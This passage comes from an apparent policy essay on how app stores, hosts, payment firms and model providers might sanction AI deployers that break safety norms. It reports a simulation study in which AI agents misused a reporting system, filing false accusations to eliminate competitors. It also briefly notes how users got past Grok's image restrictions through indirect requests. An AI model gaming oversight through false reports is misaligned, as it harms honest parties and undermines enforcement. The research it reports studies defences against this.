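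Three US senators then asked whether the companies could identify repeat offenders and monitor apps after approving them, in letters summarised in the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026). Repeat offenders are hard to identify when developers can easily take new names. Removing one app does little to a developer with dozens of others unless the store keeps a record that connects them. Removal also doesn't disable copies people have already installed. In the October tests, apps kept working on the test phones after the stores had taken them down.

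One app in the April tests shows how two sanctioners can both fail to act on the same breach. The app used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit images, and it produced a topless picture on request, though Grok's own app refused similar requests. Apple could have removed the app but didn't run the model, and xAI could have cut off the app's access to the model but didn't review the app. Neither company had alerted the developer, who said they hadn't known that Grok could produce such images and tightened the settings after hearing from researchers at the Tech Transparency Project.

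### Grok and the app stores

Grok had been the subject of a much bigger dispute that January, after users of X, Musk's social network, found that it would undress women and children in photographs that other people had posted. Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján urged Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until Musk dealt with the problem. In *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Wyden's office, the senators contrast this inaction with how quickly Apple and Google had removed apps used to report immigration raids after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

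Apple had decided that both apps broke its rules and had told their developers to produce a plan for better moderation, but both stayed in the stores and Apple appeared to be doing nothing. It rejected the first update as inadequate. It then accepted a new version of X but rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove Grok. It approved a later version of Grok after further changes. Apple described this in a January 30 letter to the three senators, which NBC News later obtained, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

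During the dispute, xAI limited image editing to paying subscribers, restricted the editing of pictures of real people and blocked image generation in some places. Apple's threat probably contributed to these changes, but it is impossible to say how much, because regulators in Britain, the European Union and California had opened investigations at about the same time.

The changes reduced the problem but did not end it. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* notes that in April, NBC News found far fewer sexualised images than in January but still documented dozens from the previous month. Some users had got round the restrictions by asking for towels, sports bras or tight costumes. In tests that month, the watchdog group found that the Grok app refused to undress women in uploaded photos. The two findings are compatible because NBC looked at what determined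 users had managed to produce, while the group tested direct requests. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had since acquired xAI, over sexualised images that Grok had made.

Apple gave Grok several chances to improve but removed dozens of smaller apps soon after receiving a list. A warning can be better than removal if it gets a service with many lawful users to fix its filters. But the senators' complaint has some merit, because a large company also has more ways to hurt the store if it removes the app.

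Apple's secrecy was a mistake, at least from other sanctioners' point of view. Apple had examined Grok, found a breach and rejected two attempts to fix it. Google, advertisers and payment firms could have used that information when deciding what to do. If Apple had entered its findings in a shared registry, they wouldn't have had to start from scratch or guess why Apple seemed to be tolerating the app.

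### How browser makers punish certificate issuers

Outside AI, independent companies have repeatedly detected breaches, traced them and punished those responsible in the system that browsers use to verify websites. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the real bank. The site presents a *certificate*, a small file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that web address. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities.

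The weakness is that any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any website. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued themselves a certificate for Google's sites, which somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Google's Chrome browser detected the false certificate because it had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites used. Most other websites had no such protection, and their owners might never have learned of a false certificate.

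Google engineers responded by designing *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs. It works roughly as follows:

1. An authority submits each new certificate to several logs, which anyone can read.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt. The log's entries are linked mathematically, so its operator can't quietly delete or alter one later.
3. The browser rejects a certificate that arrives without receipts.
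4. Website owners and researchers search the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued.

The third step matters most. An authority can leave a bad certificate out of the logs, but Chrome has refused to accept new unlogged certificates since 2018, and Apple soon adopted a similar rule. Hiding the breach therefore makes the certificate almost useless. The breach is also easy to trace, because every certificate carries the issuing authority's digital signature.

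#### Symantec and Entrust

In September 2015, Google found a certificate for its own web address in the logs. Google had never requested it. Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued it as a test. Symantec at first reported 23 such test certificates, but Google found more in a few minutes of searching. Symantec then acknowledged 164 others for existing websites and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

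In January 2017, the researcher Andrew Ayer found more improper certificates in the logs. Google's engineers concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec called this exaggerated and said only 127 were improper. Google nonetheless withdrew Chrome's trust in stages, ending in October 2018. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, held its own public discussion and set its own timetable. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, before the process was complete.

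In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that autumn, after years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Mozilla announced a similar decision about a month later, with a different cut-off date. Existing certificates continued to work until they expired, so the sanction fell mainly on Entrust and gave its customers time to switch. In January 2025, Entrust agreed to sell its certificate business to Sectigo.

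#### What AI deployers lack

Browser makers are in a much better position to impose sanctions than the sanctioners of AI deployers. They don't depend on certificate sales for their income, so they lose little by dropping a certificate authority, and a false certificate endangers their own users. Authorities must also follow detailed written rules, which leave less room for argument about whether something is a breach.

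Browsers have an even bigger advantage because a website needs every major browser to accept its certificate. If Chrome alone rejects it, most of the site's visitors see a warning, so few customers will buy from the authority that issued it. An AI deployer usually needs only one host and one payment firm. Suppose there are five sanctioners, each with an independent 60% chance of acting on a breach. The sanction succeeds 99% of the time if any one of them can make it work, but 8% of the time if all five must act.

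AI deployments have no equivalent of the log either. A browser can require a receipt because it sits between the website and the visitor. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home faces no such check, and the model's text and images carry no signature identifying the deployer.

An app store could still copy parts of the system. Because most phone users get their apps through a store, it could require developers to enter every update in a public log, including the name of each outside model the app uses. Outsiders could then see when an ordinary photo editor added new features. But the log wouldn't show an undressing tool that a developer turned on from its own server without updating the app, so the store would still have to test apps after approving them.

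### Shared records among AI companies

AI companies have begun to share some information. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. It said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. AI developers had an unusually strong incentive to share evidence in this case, because the conduct harmed Anthropic's business and its competitors had reason to fear the same treatment. Each would benefit directly from the others' evidence. A provider gains much less from warning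 others about a customer who makes fake nudes of strangers.

These arrangements also leave out many of the companies that could impose a sanction. The Forum's members are model developers who can warn one another about an account, but an image service that runs open weights has no account with any of them. The host, payment firm and app store that deal with the service need the information more. Privacy law may also limit what companies can reveal about their customers, although a business's name and a record of the breach would often be enough.

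The payment industry already has something similar to the merchant registry. Mastercard's MATCH database lists businesses whose card processing a bank has ended for reasons such as fraud or illegal transactions. An entry normally stays for five years. Banks check the database before they accept a new business, and many refuse a listed one, although they are allowed to accept it. One bank's decision therefore matters to all the others. One bank's error or a false report can also be very expensive for an innocent business.

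### What competition law allows

If all the hosts agreed to cut off the same deployers, that would deal with holdouts, but the agreement could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include an agreement among competitors not to do business with someone.

Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In the 1930s, American dress designers formed a guild to stop shops selling copies of their designs. Members refused to supply any shop that stocked copies, and the guild sent inspectors into shops and ran a tribunal to decide whether a dress was a copy. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the boycott would be illegal even if copying designs was unlawful. More recent decisions have been less strict. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court declined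 to treat a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal. It put weight on whether the group had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. The largest AI providers and cloud companies might well meet that description.

Sharing facts is safer. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers had exchanged information about builders who ordered more cement than a job required so they could profit when prices rose. The Supreme Court held that competitors could share such information to protect themselves against fraud. Each company is also generally free to choose its own customers, as long as it decides alone.

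European law has drawn a similar line. In the *Asnef-Equifax* case of 2006, the EU's Court of Justice considered a register in which lenders shared information about borrowers' debts. It held that such a register doesn't generally restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, lenders can't identify one another through it, and all of them can use it on equal terms. A register run by the few companies that develop the most advanced models might not meet the first condition.

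A registry of AI breaches should therefore hold evidence and let each sanctioner decide the penalty. It should be open to small hosts as well as large ones, and exclude prices and business plans. The leading model developers should not run it, since companies that sell closed models would gain if hosts stopped offering open-weight ones.

Competition law lets companies tell one another about a violator but makes it risky for them to promise that they will all act, so the holdout problem remains. A legislature can instead impose the same duty on every company, so that none has to rely on its competitors' promises. Under the Take It Down Act, websites that host users' posts have had to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted since May 2026. This duty does not extend to the services that make the images.

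## Preventing mistaken and malicious sanctions

A wrong entry does more damage when sanctioners share information. A faulty test or a lying competitor might put one false record in a shared registry, and within a week an innocent deployer could lose its host, its payment firm and its place in an app store. Wrongful sanctions also weaken deterrence, as calculated earlier.

### Punishment based on faulty records

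In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, the economists Ambrus and Greiner (2012) tested how much harm a few errors do. They put 339 students in Australia into groups of three that stayed together for 50 rounds. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and either kept them all, earning 20 points, or gave them all to a group account, earning each of the three members 10 points. If everyone contributed, each made 30 points, but any one student could do better by keeping the tokens.

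Some groups saw what each member had done. In the others, each contribution had a 10% chance of appearing in the public record as no contribution, but non-contributions always appeared correctly.

Students in some groups could also pay to punish one another. Each point spent on regular punishment took three points from the target, up to the target's earnings for that round. Strong punishment took six points for each point spent, with no such limit. The table shows the average profit per round after the costs of punishment.

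| Public record | No punishment | Regular punishment | Strong punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 22.80 | 23.66 | 25.45 |
| Misses 10% of contributions | 22.02 | 19.10 | 23.48 |

With an accurate record, strong punishment left students significantly better off than no punishment (*p* = 0.035), but the small gain from regular punishment could easily be due to chance. Errors in the record made little difference in groups that couldn't punish, but significantly reduced profits in groups with regular punishment (*p* = 0.024).

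It is less certain that regular punishment with a faulty record is worse than no punishment. A direct comparison of the groups found no significant difference (*p* = 0.319), but a regression on data from all six versions found a significant loss. When the record had errors, strong punishment did significantly better than regular punishment (*p* = 0.033) but not significantly better than no punishment.

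With a faulty record, regular punishment raised the average contribution from 4.0 to 9.6 tokens. Each student gained about 2.8 points a round from the higher contributions but lost about 5.7 from giving and receiving punishment. Strong punishment raised the average contribution to 16.0 tokens. Each student then gained 6 points and lost only about 4.5, because students used strong punishment less.

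Punishment made students who had kept their tokens more likely to contribute in the next round, by roughly 4 percentage points for each point that others spent on regular punishment. It made students who had contributed about 10 percentage points less likely to do so again. A faulty record leads to more of this unfair punishment of contributors.

Contributors punished because of an error in the record reduced their contributions much less than those punished despite a correct record. Perhaps the first group could see the mistake and didn't take the punishment as spite. If so, explaining a sanction to a deployer may limit the damage when the sanction is a mistake.

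### Deciding by majority vote

In a second experiment, Ambrus and Greiner (2019, *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*) put 480 students into groups of five for 20 rounds. In some groups, members punished individually. In others, they voted, and a member lost 60 points if at least three of the other four agreed. In the rest, the computer picked one member's decision at random and applied it on behalf of all four. A punishment by the whole group cost the same in each version.

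Students earned the most when their group voted on punishment. When the record missed 10% of contributions, voters averaged 57.97 points a round, compared with 50.92 for students who punished individually and 45.93 for those in groups where one member decided. Voting also had a clear lead when the record was accurate.

The main advantage of voting was that it stopped malicious punishment. Students acting individually took an average of 2.1 points a round from members whose record showed a contribution, perhaps out of spite or revenge. Students who voted took almost nothing from these members, because a majority rarely supported punishing them. Voters still punished apparent non-contributors about as much as individuals did.

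Voting couldn't correct errors in the record because all the voters saw the same record. These errors significantly reduced voters' profits, from 65.18 points to 57.97. Similarly, if five companies vote on a sanction after reading the same registry entry, they may stop a competitor with a grudge from imposing one, but they will all repeat any testing error in the entry. At least one of them should run its own test of the service.

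### How far students resemble firms

Three students are a poor model of thousands of firms. Each student could watch both of the others and gained directly when they contributed, whereas a payment firm can't watch every deployer and gains little when an image service turns on its filter. The stakes also differ. The students earned about A$29 each and often did best to ignore an unfair loss, but a company that loses its payment processor may close. A company may also react less emotionally than a student, though its managers could still decide that a filter isn't worth paying for if it doesn't protect them from sanctions.

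*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which tested 360 versions of the game on 7,100 people in groups of 2 to 20. Depending on the version, the effect of punishment on a group's welfare ranged from a 44% loss to a 43% gain. On average, punishment increased contributions but reduced welfare.

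In experiments by Alsobay and colleagues, punishment worked better when members could talk to one another. Whether they could talk was by far the best predictor of how well punishment worked, while the strength of a punishment relative to its cost hardly mattered for the predictions. Experts on these games predicted the results no better than the general public did. The experiments didn't vary errors in the record, so they couldn't test whether talking helps to correct them. But the results are some reason to let deployers and sanctioners talk before a penalty, and a reason to distrust any single version of the game as a guide to AI policy.

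### AI agents that report their competitors

The students had no way to accuse one another falsely. Deployers do, and their AI agents could file accusations by the thousand. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated agents that could report one another for breaking norms. They used three environments:

- **Marketing.** Between 16 and 64 agents advertise products on a social network, and simulated users vote for their favourite posts. The norms ban deceptive claims, among other things.
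- **Chatbots.** Two agents at a time answer the same request, and simulated users choose the better answer. The norms ban harmful content and violations of privacy.
- **Fishing.** Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake. If they catch too much, the fish die out and everyone loses. The norms require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

Half the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made one set of bad agents by fine-tuning a language model on bad advice and insecure code, neither related to the three environments. They made others with prompts that ranged from telling the agent to win at all costs to explicitly telling it to misuse the reporting system.

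In the first simulations, a single report removed an agent for the rest of the 15 rounds. The fine-tuned bad agents soon exploited this by filing mostly false reports in the marketing and chatbot environments, where the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents discussed using reports to eliminate competitors in their written reasoning, although nobody had trained them to do so.

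In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations. An agent that overfishes leaves less for everyone, so even a selfish competitor gains by reporting it. In marketing, removing an honest competitor is just as profitable as removing a dishonest one. Sanctioners should therefore be most suspicious of reports from companies that compete with the accused for customers. But even in fishing, self-interest did not reliably prevent false reports. When prompts told the bad agents to win at all costs, false reports eliminated most of the agents within three rounds.

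#### A reliability score for accusers

One remedy is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt had a small language model do this, which helped, but a liar could try again in the next round. They then removed any agent whose report failed the check. This stopped the repeated lies but punished an honest mistake as harshly as a campaign of false reports.

Their most consistent method gives each agent a score for its reliability as an accuser:

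1. Every agent starts with a score of 2/3.
2. When an agent reports another, the system adds the accuser's score to a suspicion total for the accused.
3. When the total reaches 2/3, the small model checks the accused agent's recent actions. One report from an agent with a clean record is enough to trigger a check.
4. If the check finds a clear violation, the system removes the accused. Whatever the result, it updates the accusers' scores and resets the total to zero.

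After *v* accurate reports and *f* false ones, an agent's score is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

A new agent's first false report halves its score to 1/3, and a second halves it again to 1/6. The agent needs six accurate reports to recover from one false report, and 18 to recover from two.

The growing penalty limits how many false reports an agent can offset with accurate ones. Under a simpler score that counts both kinds equally, an agent could file one false report for every two accurate ones and never fall below its starting score. Out of 300 reports, 100 could be false, compared with only nine under the growing penalty.

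#### Where the score works and where it fails

Ye and Steinhardt compared how quickly each method removed agents that had broken a norm with how quickly it removed those that hadn't. On their scale, removing agents at random scores 1, and higher is better. These are the results for the fine-tuned agents:

| Method | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone who is reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
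| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false accusers | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Simple reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The score with growing penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent. In the comparison that Ye and Steinhardt highlight, their best method removed the same share of bad agents as the original system but only half as many good ones.

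The reliability score did less well against agents explicitly instructed to misuse reports. Removing false accusers worked better against these agents in all three environments, scoring 6.83 in the chatbot environment compared with 1.83 for the reliability score. Under the reliability score, a liar loses influence but stays in the system until another agent reports it for breaking a norm.

The simulations also had a fixed set of agents. On a real platform, a liar could open a new account and start again with a score of 2/3. Several accounts could also work together, and the calculation of nine false reports in 300 doesn't cover that case.

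Judging a breach was easier than it would be in practice, because every action belonged to a known agent, the small model could see what the accused had done in the last three rounds, and nobody tried to fool it. To measure the results, Ye and Steinhardt used a more capable model that also read each agent's reasoning, and counted an agent as a violator if it clearly broke a norm even once. This model's verdicts matched those of a more expensive one for 81% to 89% of agents, so some of the "good" agents in the results may have been violators.

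### Starting with a small penalty

A growing penalty can also be fair to the accused. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations. One of the eight design principles she drew from them was *graduated sanctions*, which typically start small and depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.

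Ostrom knew from research on crime that a penalty must outweigh the gain from an offence, so she was puzzled that many of the initial penalties she found were far too small to do so. In *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, she explains them as information. The offender learns that somebody noticed and would probably notice again, and everyone else sees that the rules still apply. A person who broke a rule by mistake can correct the mistake without losing the community's trust.

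The historical evidence for graduated sanctions is mixed. Ostrom reports that 24 of 33 studies of her principles supported them moderately or strongly. But *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) examined the written rules of 24 long-lived commons and found graduated sanctions uncommon in the Netherlands and almost absent in Spain and England. Written rules wouldn't mention a quiet word with a neighbour, so the study may have missed the mildest first steps.

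Some of the Dutch rules would suit AI deployers well. In Coevorden in 1617, anyone who put unbranded animals on the common paid a one-*daalder* fine and had eight days to brand them. An owner who missed the deadline paid another *daalder*, and one who still refused lost the animals.

Graduated penalties protect innocent deployers from occasional testing errors. Suppose a monthly test has the same error rates as before, catching 90% of violators and wrongly flagging 2% of compliant deployers. A deployer's first failure in a year brings a notice, the second a short suspension, and the third closure of its account. Over a year, a compliant deployer has a 22% chance of receiving at least a notice, but only a 2.3% chance of a suspension and a 0.15% chance of losing its account.

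Waiting for repeated failures delays sanctions against real violators. A persistent violator keeps its account for 3.3 months on average, compared with 1.1 months if the first failure closed it. If the breach earns $20,000 a month, the violator gains about $44,000 from the extra time. The protection against mistaken sanctions also depends on errors being unrelated from month to month. A compliant deployer with an unusual system prompt may fail every time, so it would need a chance to explain.

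Small first penalties make little sense when checks are rare. In the first deterrence example, a violator faces a 2% monthly chance of a sanction, so it would typically operate for years before receiving even a notice. The resource users Ostrom studied often worked alongside one another and could expect to notice a second offence. Sanctioners who can't should start with a larger penalty unless the breach looks accidental.

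Who receives the money from fines may also affect how large they are. In a computer model from Zosh and colleagues' *Evolving Sustainable Institutions*, graduated fines could emerge when a planner couldn't redistribute the money, but very harsh fines emerged when it could. If a fund shares fines among complying deployers, the fines might therefore need a cap.

### Notice, reply and appeal

A notice should identify the norm, describe the evidence and explain how to fix the problem. It should include enough examples for the deployer to check the claim, but not reveal the whole test. A host can forward the notice to a customer without revealing the customer's name to the accuser.

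How long the deployer gets to answer should depend on the harm that continues in the meantime. Compare an agent that seems to be breaking into a hospital's computers with one whose operator can't be reached because the contact address doesn't work. A model provider might handle them like this:

| Step | Suspected break-in | Broken contact address |
|---|---|---|
| Check the evidence | One hour | Two days, to try the address again |
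| First action | Pause the agent's access | Send a notice |
| Chance to answer | Three days, during the pause | 14 days, while the agent keeps running |
| Penalty without a good answer | Close the account | Pause access for a day, then longer if nothing changes |
| Appeal | Seven days, with the account closed | 14 days, before any penalty |

Suppose the break-in does $50,000 of harm a day, the broken address does $20 a day, and an innocent deployer loses $2,000 for each day without access. The hour of checking then costs the hospital about $2,000. The slower timetable, which can take 30 days to reach a penalty, would cost it $1.5 million. Over the same 30 days, the broken address would do $600 of harm.

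Suppose the provider is 80% sure in both cases. Waiting three days for an answer about the break-in would cause an expected $120,000 of harm, while pausing access would cost an innocent deployer an expected $1,200, so the provider should pause first. Waiting 14 days for an answer about the broken address would cause an expected $224 of harm, while a pause of that length would cost an innocent deployer an expected $5,600, so the provider should ask first.

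Acting before an appeal is decided can still harm innocent deployers. If the provider rejects an innocent deployer's explanation of the supposed break-in, the deployer could be offline for ten days and lose $20,000 before it wins its appeal. The provider could reduce this loss by pausing only the agent's access to outside systems, or by promising to compensate deployers for mistakes.

#### Undoing a mistake

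A mistaken sanction does less damage if it is easy to reverse. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, and then sent GitHub a copyright complaint about copies of it. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories (project pages), according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The complaint affected far more people than Anthropic intended because the repository it named was part of a network of copies connected to Anthropic's own public project.

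Analytics Insight's *Anthropic counters massive code leak with 8000 copyright takedowns* reports that Anthropic withdrew its copyright complaint for all but one repository and 96 copies of it, and that GitHub restored the others. The final complaint covered only about 1% of the repositories that GitHub had disabled. A host enforcing safety norms could make the same error if it removed every model related to one that broke a norm.

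Many wrongful sanctions affect a single little-known customer, and nobody will notice them unless that customer appeals. Anthropic lets people appeal account bans through an online form, but its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* promises only a reply as soon as possible. A small company that depends on its account would need a deadline for that reply.

Anthropic publishes the results. The table combines figures from its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) pages. The appeal figures for late 2025 come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, an article that quotes an earlier version of *System Trust and Reporting*.

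| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The number of bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a ban. The figures cover all kinds of accounts, not just those of API deployers.

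The appeal figures also leave a wide range of possible error rates. If the only mistaken bans in early 2026 were the ones Anthropic overturned, there were 42,000, or 0.4% of the total. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, there were about 1.2 million. The true number is probably well below that, since people who create fake accounts have little reason to appeal. Anthropic could estimate it by reviewing a random sample of unappealed bans.

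An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision. The deployer should be able to dispute the rule as well as the facts, because a penalty can be wrong even when the test behind it is accurate. For example, pressure from payment firms led Civitai to remove lawful images of clothed people.

### Making false accusations costly

One way to discourage false reports is to require a deposit, which the accuser loses if the report turns out to be false. A competitor that would gain *G* from a sanction, and whose false report has a chance *s* of succeeding, will lose money by lying if the deposit is more than

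*s* × *G* / (1 − *s*).

If the competitor would gain $50,000 and 10% of false reports succeed, the deposit must be about $5,600. If better checks reduce that rate to 2%, about $1,000 is enough. The smaller deposit also makes reporting cheaper for honest accusers. An honest accuser whose reports fail 10% of the time would lose an average of about $100 per report instead of $560.

Even a $1,000 deposit would deter many victims. A woman who finds a fake nude image of herself may only ever report one service, so she has no earlier reports to show she is reliable. She should be able to report it without a deposit, and her report should trigger a check whatever her reliability score. Competitors and accounts that file many reports should have to pay the deposit.

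A report that fails a check may still be honest. The deployer may have fixed its filter before the check, or the checker may have missed the breach. Sanctioners could return the accuser's deposit after a first failed report that included real evidence, and keep it after repeated failures. They should reserve the harshest penalties, such as a ban on further reports, for accusers who invented evidence. US copyright law similarly makes people liable for damages if they knowingly misrepresent that material is infringing, but not if they make an honest mistake.

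## Acting when no deployer can be identified

A sanctioner can be certain that someone broke a norm but not know whom to penalise. Penalising a whole group works badly when the group is large, so sanctioners may do better to collect a name or a deposit in advance, turn away agents that don't identify themselves, or place duties on companies they can already find, such as hosts and model developers.

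### Identity checks

Some providers already ask customers who they are. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains that the company may check a business's records, a person's identity or both before allowing access to certain models and features. Singh (2025) reported that a government-issued ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days and that some organisations didn't qualify.

The 90-day limit makes a ban more costly. If a breach earns $20,000 a month, a banned deployer that has to wait 90 days loses up to $60,000, unless it uses somebody else's ID or moves to another provider.

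Anthropic's identity checks require an original, physical photo ID. However, the checks apply to certain consumer uses, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks*, so many API deployers may never face one.

An identity check helps only with the last step of an investigation, tracing an account to a person. In the earlier example, investigators who completed each of four steps 80% of the time identified someone in 41% of cases. A perfect identity check would raise that to only 51%, because investigators would still have to trace the output to a model, a server and an account. The check also denies access to honest customers without an accepted ID.

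### Deposits

A provider could also ask for a deposit, or bond, and keep it if investigators trace a breach to the account. A deployer that wanted to continue would then have to pay another. If everyone can see the breach, the deposit must be at least

*g* / (*a* − *q0*),

where *a* is the monthly chance that investigators trace the breach to the right account, and *g* and *q0* are the monthly gain and the chance of false attribution, as before. Suppose *g* is again $20,000 and *q0* is 0.5%, and deployers borrow the deposit at 1% interest a month. An honest deployer pays the interest and also risks losing the deposit by mistake.

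| Monthly chance of tracing a breach | Deposit needed | Monthly cost to an honest deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $50,600 | $760 |
| 10% | $210,500 | $3,160 |
| 2% | $1.33 million | $20,000 |

At a 10% chance, a small firm that makes less than $3,160 a month from its AI service would be better off closing it. At a 2% chance, honest deployers would pay as much as the breach earns.

The advantage of a deposit over a fine is that the provider already holds the money, so a deployer with few assets can't escape the penalty by being unable to pay. But such a deployer may not be able to raise the deposit either.

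Smaller deposits for smaller accounts would keep more of these deployers in business. If a provider limits an account's use so that a breach can earn at most $500 a month, a deposit of about $5,300 is enough at a 10% chance of tracing. A violator who split a $20,000 operation among 40 such accounts wouldn't save any money, since each account would need its own deposit.

The provider also has to keep the deposit for a while after an account closes, or violators will withdraw their money before investigators finish. Microsoft, for example, took seven months to name the first members of Storm-2139.

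If investigators never link the breach to an account, *a* is zero, and a $10 million deposit deters a violator no more than a $10 deposit, because the provider never has grounds to keep it. This happens with an unmarked image that could have come from any of a hundred services, and with someone who runs downloaded weights at home and has never paid a deposit. A stolen API key is worse, because the deposit at risk belongs to the victim of the theft.

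### Refusing unidentified agents

A website can refuse any agent that doesn't present a credential linking it to a responsible operator. The site then has less need to trace misbehaving agents. But it must be able to trust the credential and tell agents from people, which is hard if an agent uses an ordinary browser and a human name.

Whether refusal is worthwhile depends largely on how many harmless agents have credentials. Suppose 10,000 unidentified agents visit a site each month. Twenty of them cause $500 of damage each, and each of the others is worth $2 to the site. Refusing all 10,000 prevents $10,000 of damage but costs the site $19,960. If half the harmless agents obtain credentials, refusing the remaining agents costs $9,980, slightly less than the damage it prevents.

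Anonymity also becomes a stronger reason for suspicion as more harmless agents identify themselves. If 9,000 of the harmless agents obtain credentials, the share of unidentified agents that cause damage rises from 0.2% to 2%. The remaining 980 harmless agents then come under more suspicion, although some of their operators may have good reasons for staying anonymous.

When hardly anyone can prove that they meet a rule's requirements, refusing by default can shut out everyone. Khawam describes how Anthropic disabled two models worldwide in June 2026 because it couldn't verify its users' nationalities.

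Sites can reduce this burden by letting unidentified agents read public pages but not post, spend money or run code. But each site's rule applies only on that site. If matplotlib had automatically refused MJ Rathbun's submission, the agent could still have published its attack on Scott Shambaugh elsewhere.

### Holding the host or network operator responsible

Hosts are usually easier to find than their customers, and they can often act on a breach. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse.

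Relying on intermediaries is most convincing for hosts that run the model themselves. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, notes that such hosts may be able to monitor use much as an application developer can. A site that only stores weights can remove a model made for abuse but can't see what people do with their copies. A broadband company knows which household uses an IP address but knows little about the software running there.

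A law that made hosts pay for all the harm their customers cause would hurt small deployers. Suppose a host earns $50 a month from a small customer whose service has a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of causing $1 million of harm. The host's expected liability is $100 a month, so it will either turn away such customers or more than double its price.

If the host has to pay only when it fails to act on a valid notice, and it acts in time on 95% of notices, its expected cost falls to $5, so it can afford to keep small customers. But victims receive nothing from the host for harm before the notice, and nothing at all for that harm if nobody can find the deployer.

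A broadband company could also forward notices to its subscribers. This would be enough for many of the careless operators in the survey of exposed Ollama hosts. Disconnection should be a last resort, since it cuts off everyone in the household.

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a much broader rule, an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). It would penalise hosts for a model's origin, even if none of their customers had broken a safety norm.

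### Holding the developer responsible

Even if thousands of unknown deployers run a model, a fingerprint can often identify its developer. The developer can't control what each deployer does, but it decided how to train and test the model. Partnership on AI lists measures developers can take, including filtering harmful material from the training data and supplying safety tools to the companies that build on the model. Before release, developers can also fine-tune their own model to behave as badly as possible, to learn what others could do with it.

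These measures work better against carelessness than malice, because a careless deployer may use a filter that comes with the model, while a malicious one will remove it. If developers had to pay for every malicious use, they might stop publishing weights, and the many lawful users would lose access to them too.

#### How a weak rule for deployers can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that setting safety requirements only for the companies that adapt AI models, and not for the models' developers, can make products less safe.

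In the simplest version, a creator builds a general-purpose AI system and brings it to safety level *x*. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and raises its safety to *y*. Customers pay more for safer products, so the two companies share revenue equal to *y*. The creator's work costs *x*² and the specialist's costs (*y* − *x*)², so each further improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose they split revenue equally. The model then works like this:

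1. Without regulation, the creator brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Beyond that, further safety would cost each company more than its half of the extra revenue.
2. A regulator requires specialists to reach at least 0.49. This seems harmless, since they already reach 0.5.
3. The creator realises that the specialist must now reach 0.49 even from a starting point of zero. It stops investing in safety, which saves it 0.0625 and reduces its revenue by only 0.005.
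4. The specialist has to do all the work. This uses up nearly all its revenue, so it stops at the legal minimum of 0.49.

The table shows this case along with some stronger rules.

| Rule | Creator's safety level | Final safety level | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
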